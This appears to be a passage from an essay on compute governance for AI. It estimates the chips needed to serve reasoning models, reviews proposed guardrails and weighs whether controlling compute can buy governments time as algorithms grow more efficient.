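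Control over chips may survive this change better than thresholds do. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters that reasons for 100,000 tokens, at a cost of 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per answer. Ten million such answers a day would occupy

10⁷ × 2 × 10¹⁶ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 86,400) ≈ 7,800 H100s

while answers of 1,000 tokens would need only 78. Real services would need more in both cases, because chips often run far below 30 per cent of their peak speed when they generate text. A company or government that wanted to use a reasoning model on a large scale would therefore still need a big data centre. But one answer takes only about a minute of a single H100's time on the same assumptions. Restricting chips can limit how widely an organisation uses such a model, but it can't stop one person with a copy from asking a few dangerous questions.

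### Control of compute as a source of power

Other critics fear that control over compute would work and that the people in charge would abuse it. Sastry and colleagues cited Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, who both warned in 2023 about concentrating power over AI. Large companies might shape the rules to keep out competitors, and a government could use its authority over computing to watch or punish opponents.

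Some proposals would greatly concentrate control. Heim raised the possibility of a "compute bank", modelled on proposals for an international nuclear fuel bank, in which a new international agency would manage data centres and decide who could use them. He presented it as an extreme example, not a recommendation. Multiparty control stops one developer from acting alone, but it has a similar problem, because anyone whose approval is necessary can block work that would benefit everyone else.

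Sastry and colleagues proposed five guardrails:

- Leave small-scale AI computing and chips for other purposes alone.
- Use methods that protect privacy.
- Control compute in advance only for risks too serious to leave until after the harm.
- Review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
- Write limits on the regulator's powers, and ways to challenge its decisions, into the rules.

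The first guardrail protects ordinary people most, and it is convincing as long as dangerous capabilities require enormous clusters. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no university laboratory or start-up would buy enough cloud computing for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Efficiency gains gradually weaken this guardrail. At the threefold rate, a capability that needs 4,300 H100s today would need only 300, the number of GPUs Stanford had in late 2024, after about two and a half years. A government would then have to choose between lowering its threshold, which would mean supervising universities, small companies and eventually individuals, and keeping the threshold high to protect them, which would mean losing control of the capability. None of the five guardrails removes this choice, though a yearly review would at least force officials to make it openly.

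### Buying time at the frontier

Defenders accept that no government can use compute to keep a particular capability scarce for ever. They reply that more efficient algorithms have two effects. They let more people reach an existing level of capability, which Heim calls the "access effect", and they let the developers with the most compute reach a higher one. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year while algorithms become three times as efficient, the frontier after two years uses 16 times as much compute, and each operation accomplishes nine times as much. The result is equivalent to

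16 × 9 = 144

times the original compute with the original methods. Small developers can now match the old frontier, but the few companies at the new one are far ahead. Governments that supervise those companies would still be likely to see new capabilities before they spread.

This reply is convincing about visibility. Whether it is convincing about safety depends, as Sastry and colleagues recognised, on whether the danger is relative or absolute. If the danger comes from cyberattacks, defenders with much better AI may be able to repair software faster than attackers can break into it. But a model that can help design a pandemic virus remains dangerous even if someone else has a better one, so governments would have to use the interval to prepare, for example by improving vaccines and screening DNA orders.

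Heim made only a limited claim for compute. He told Wiblin and Harris that controlling it "buys us a couple of more years", then guessed that the total might be more than 10, 20 or even 30 years. He also called compute a blunt tool that governments always had to combine with others. Wiblin imagined that after that, AI systems run by governments and large companies would watch for dangerous ones and fight them faster than people could follow. Heim thought the defence might be more manual, but he didn't claim to know.

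Later work, such as Ben Buchanan's 2025 interview and *The Closing Window* (2026), also considers how long governments have to act. If the faster estimates of algorithmic progress are right, hundreds of organisations may be able to train a model with a dangerous capability only two or three years after that capability first appears. A new chip design with built-in reporting could take longer than that to reach most data centres, but governments could introduce reporting rules and customer checks in time.
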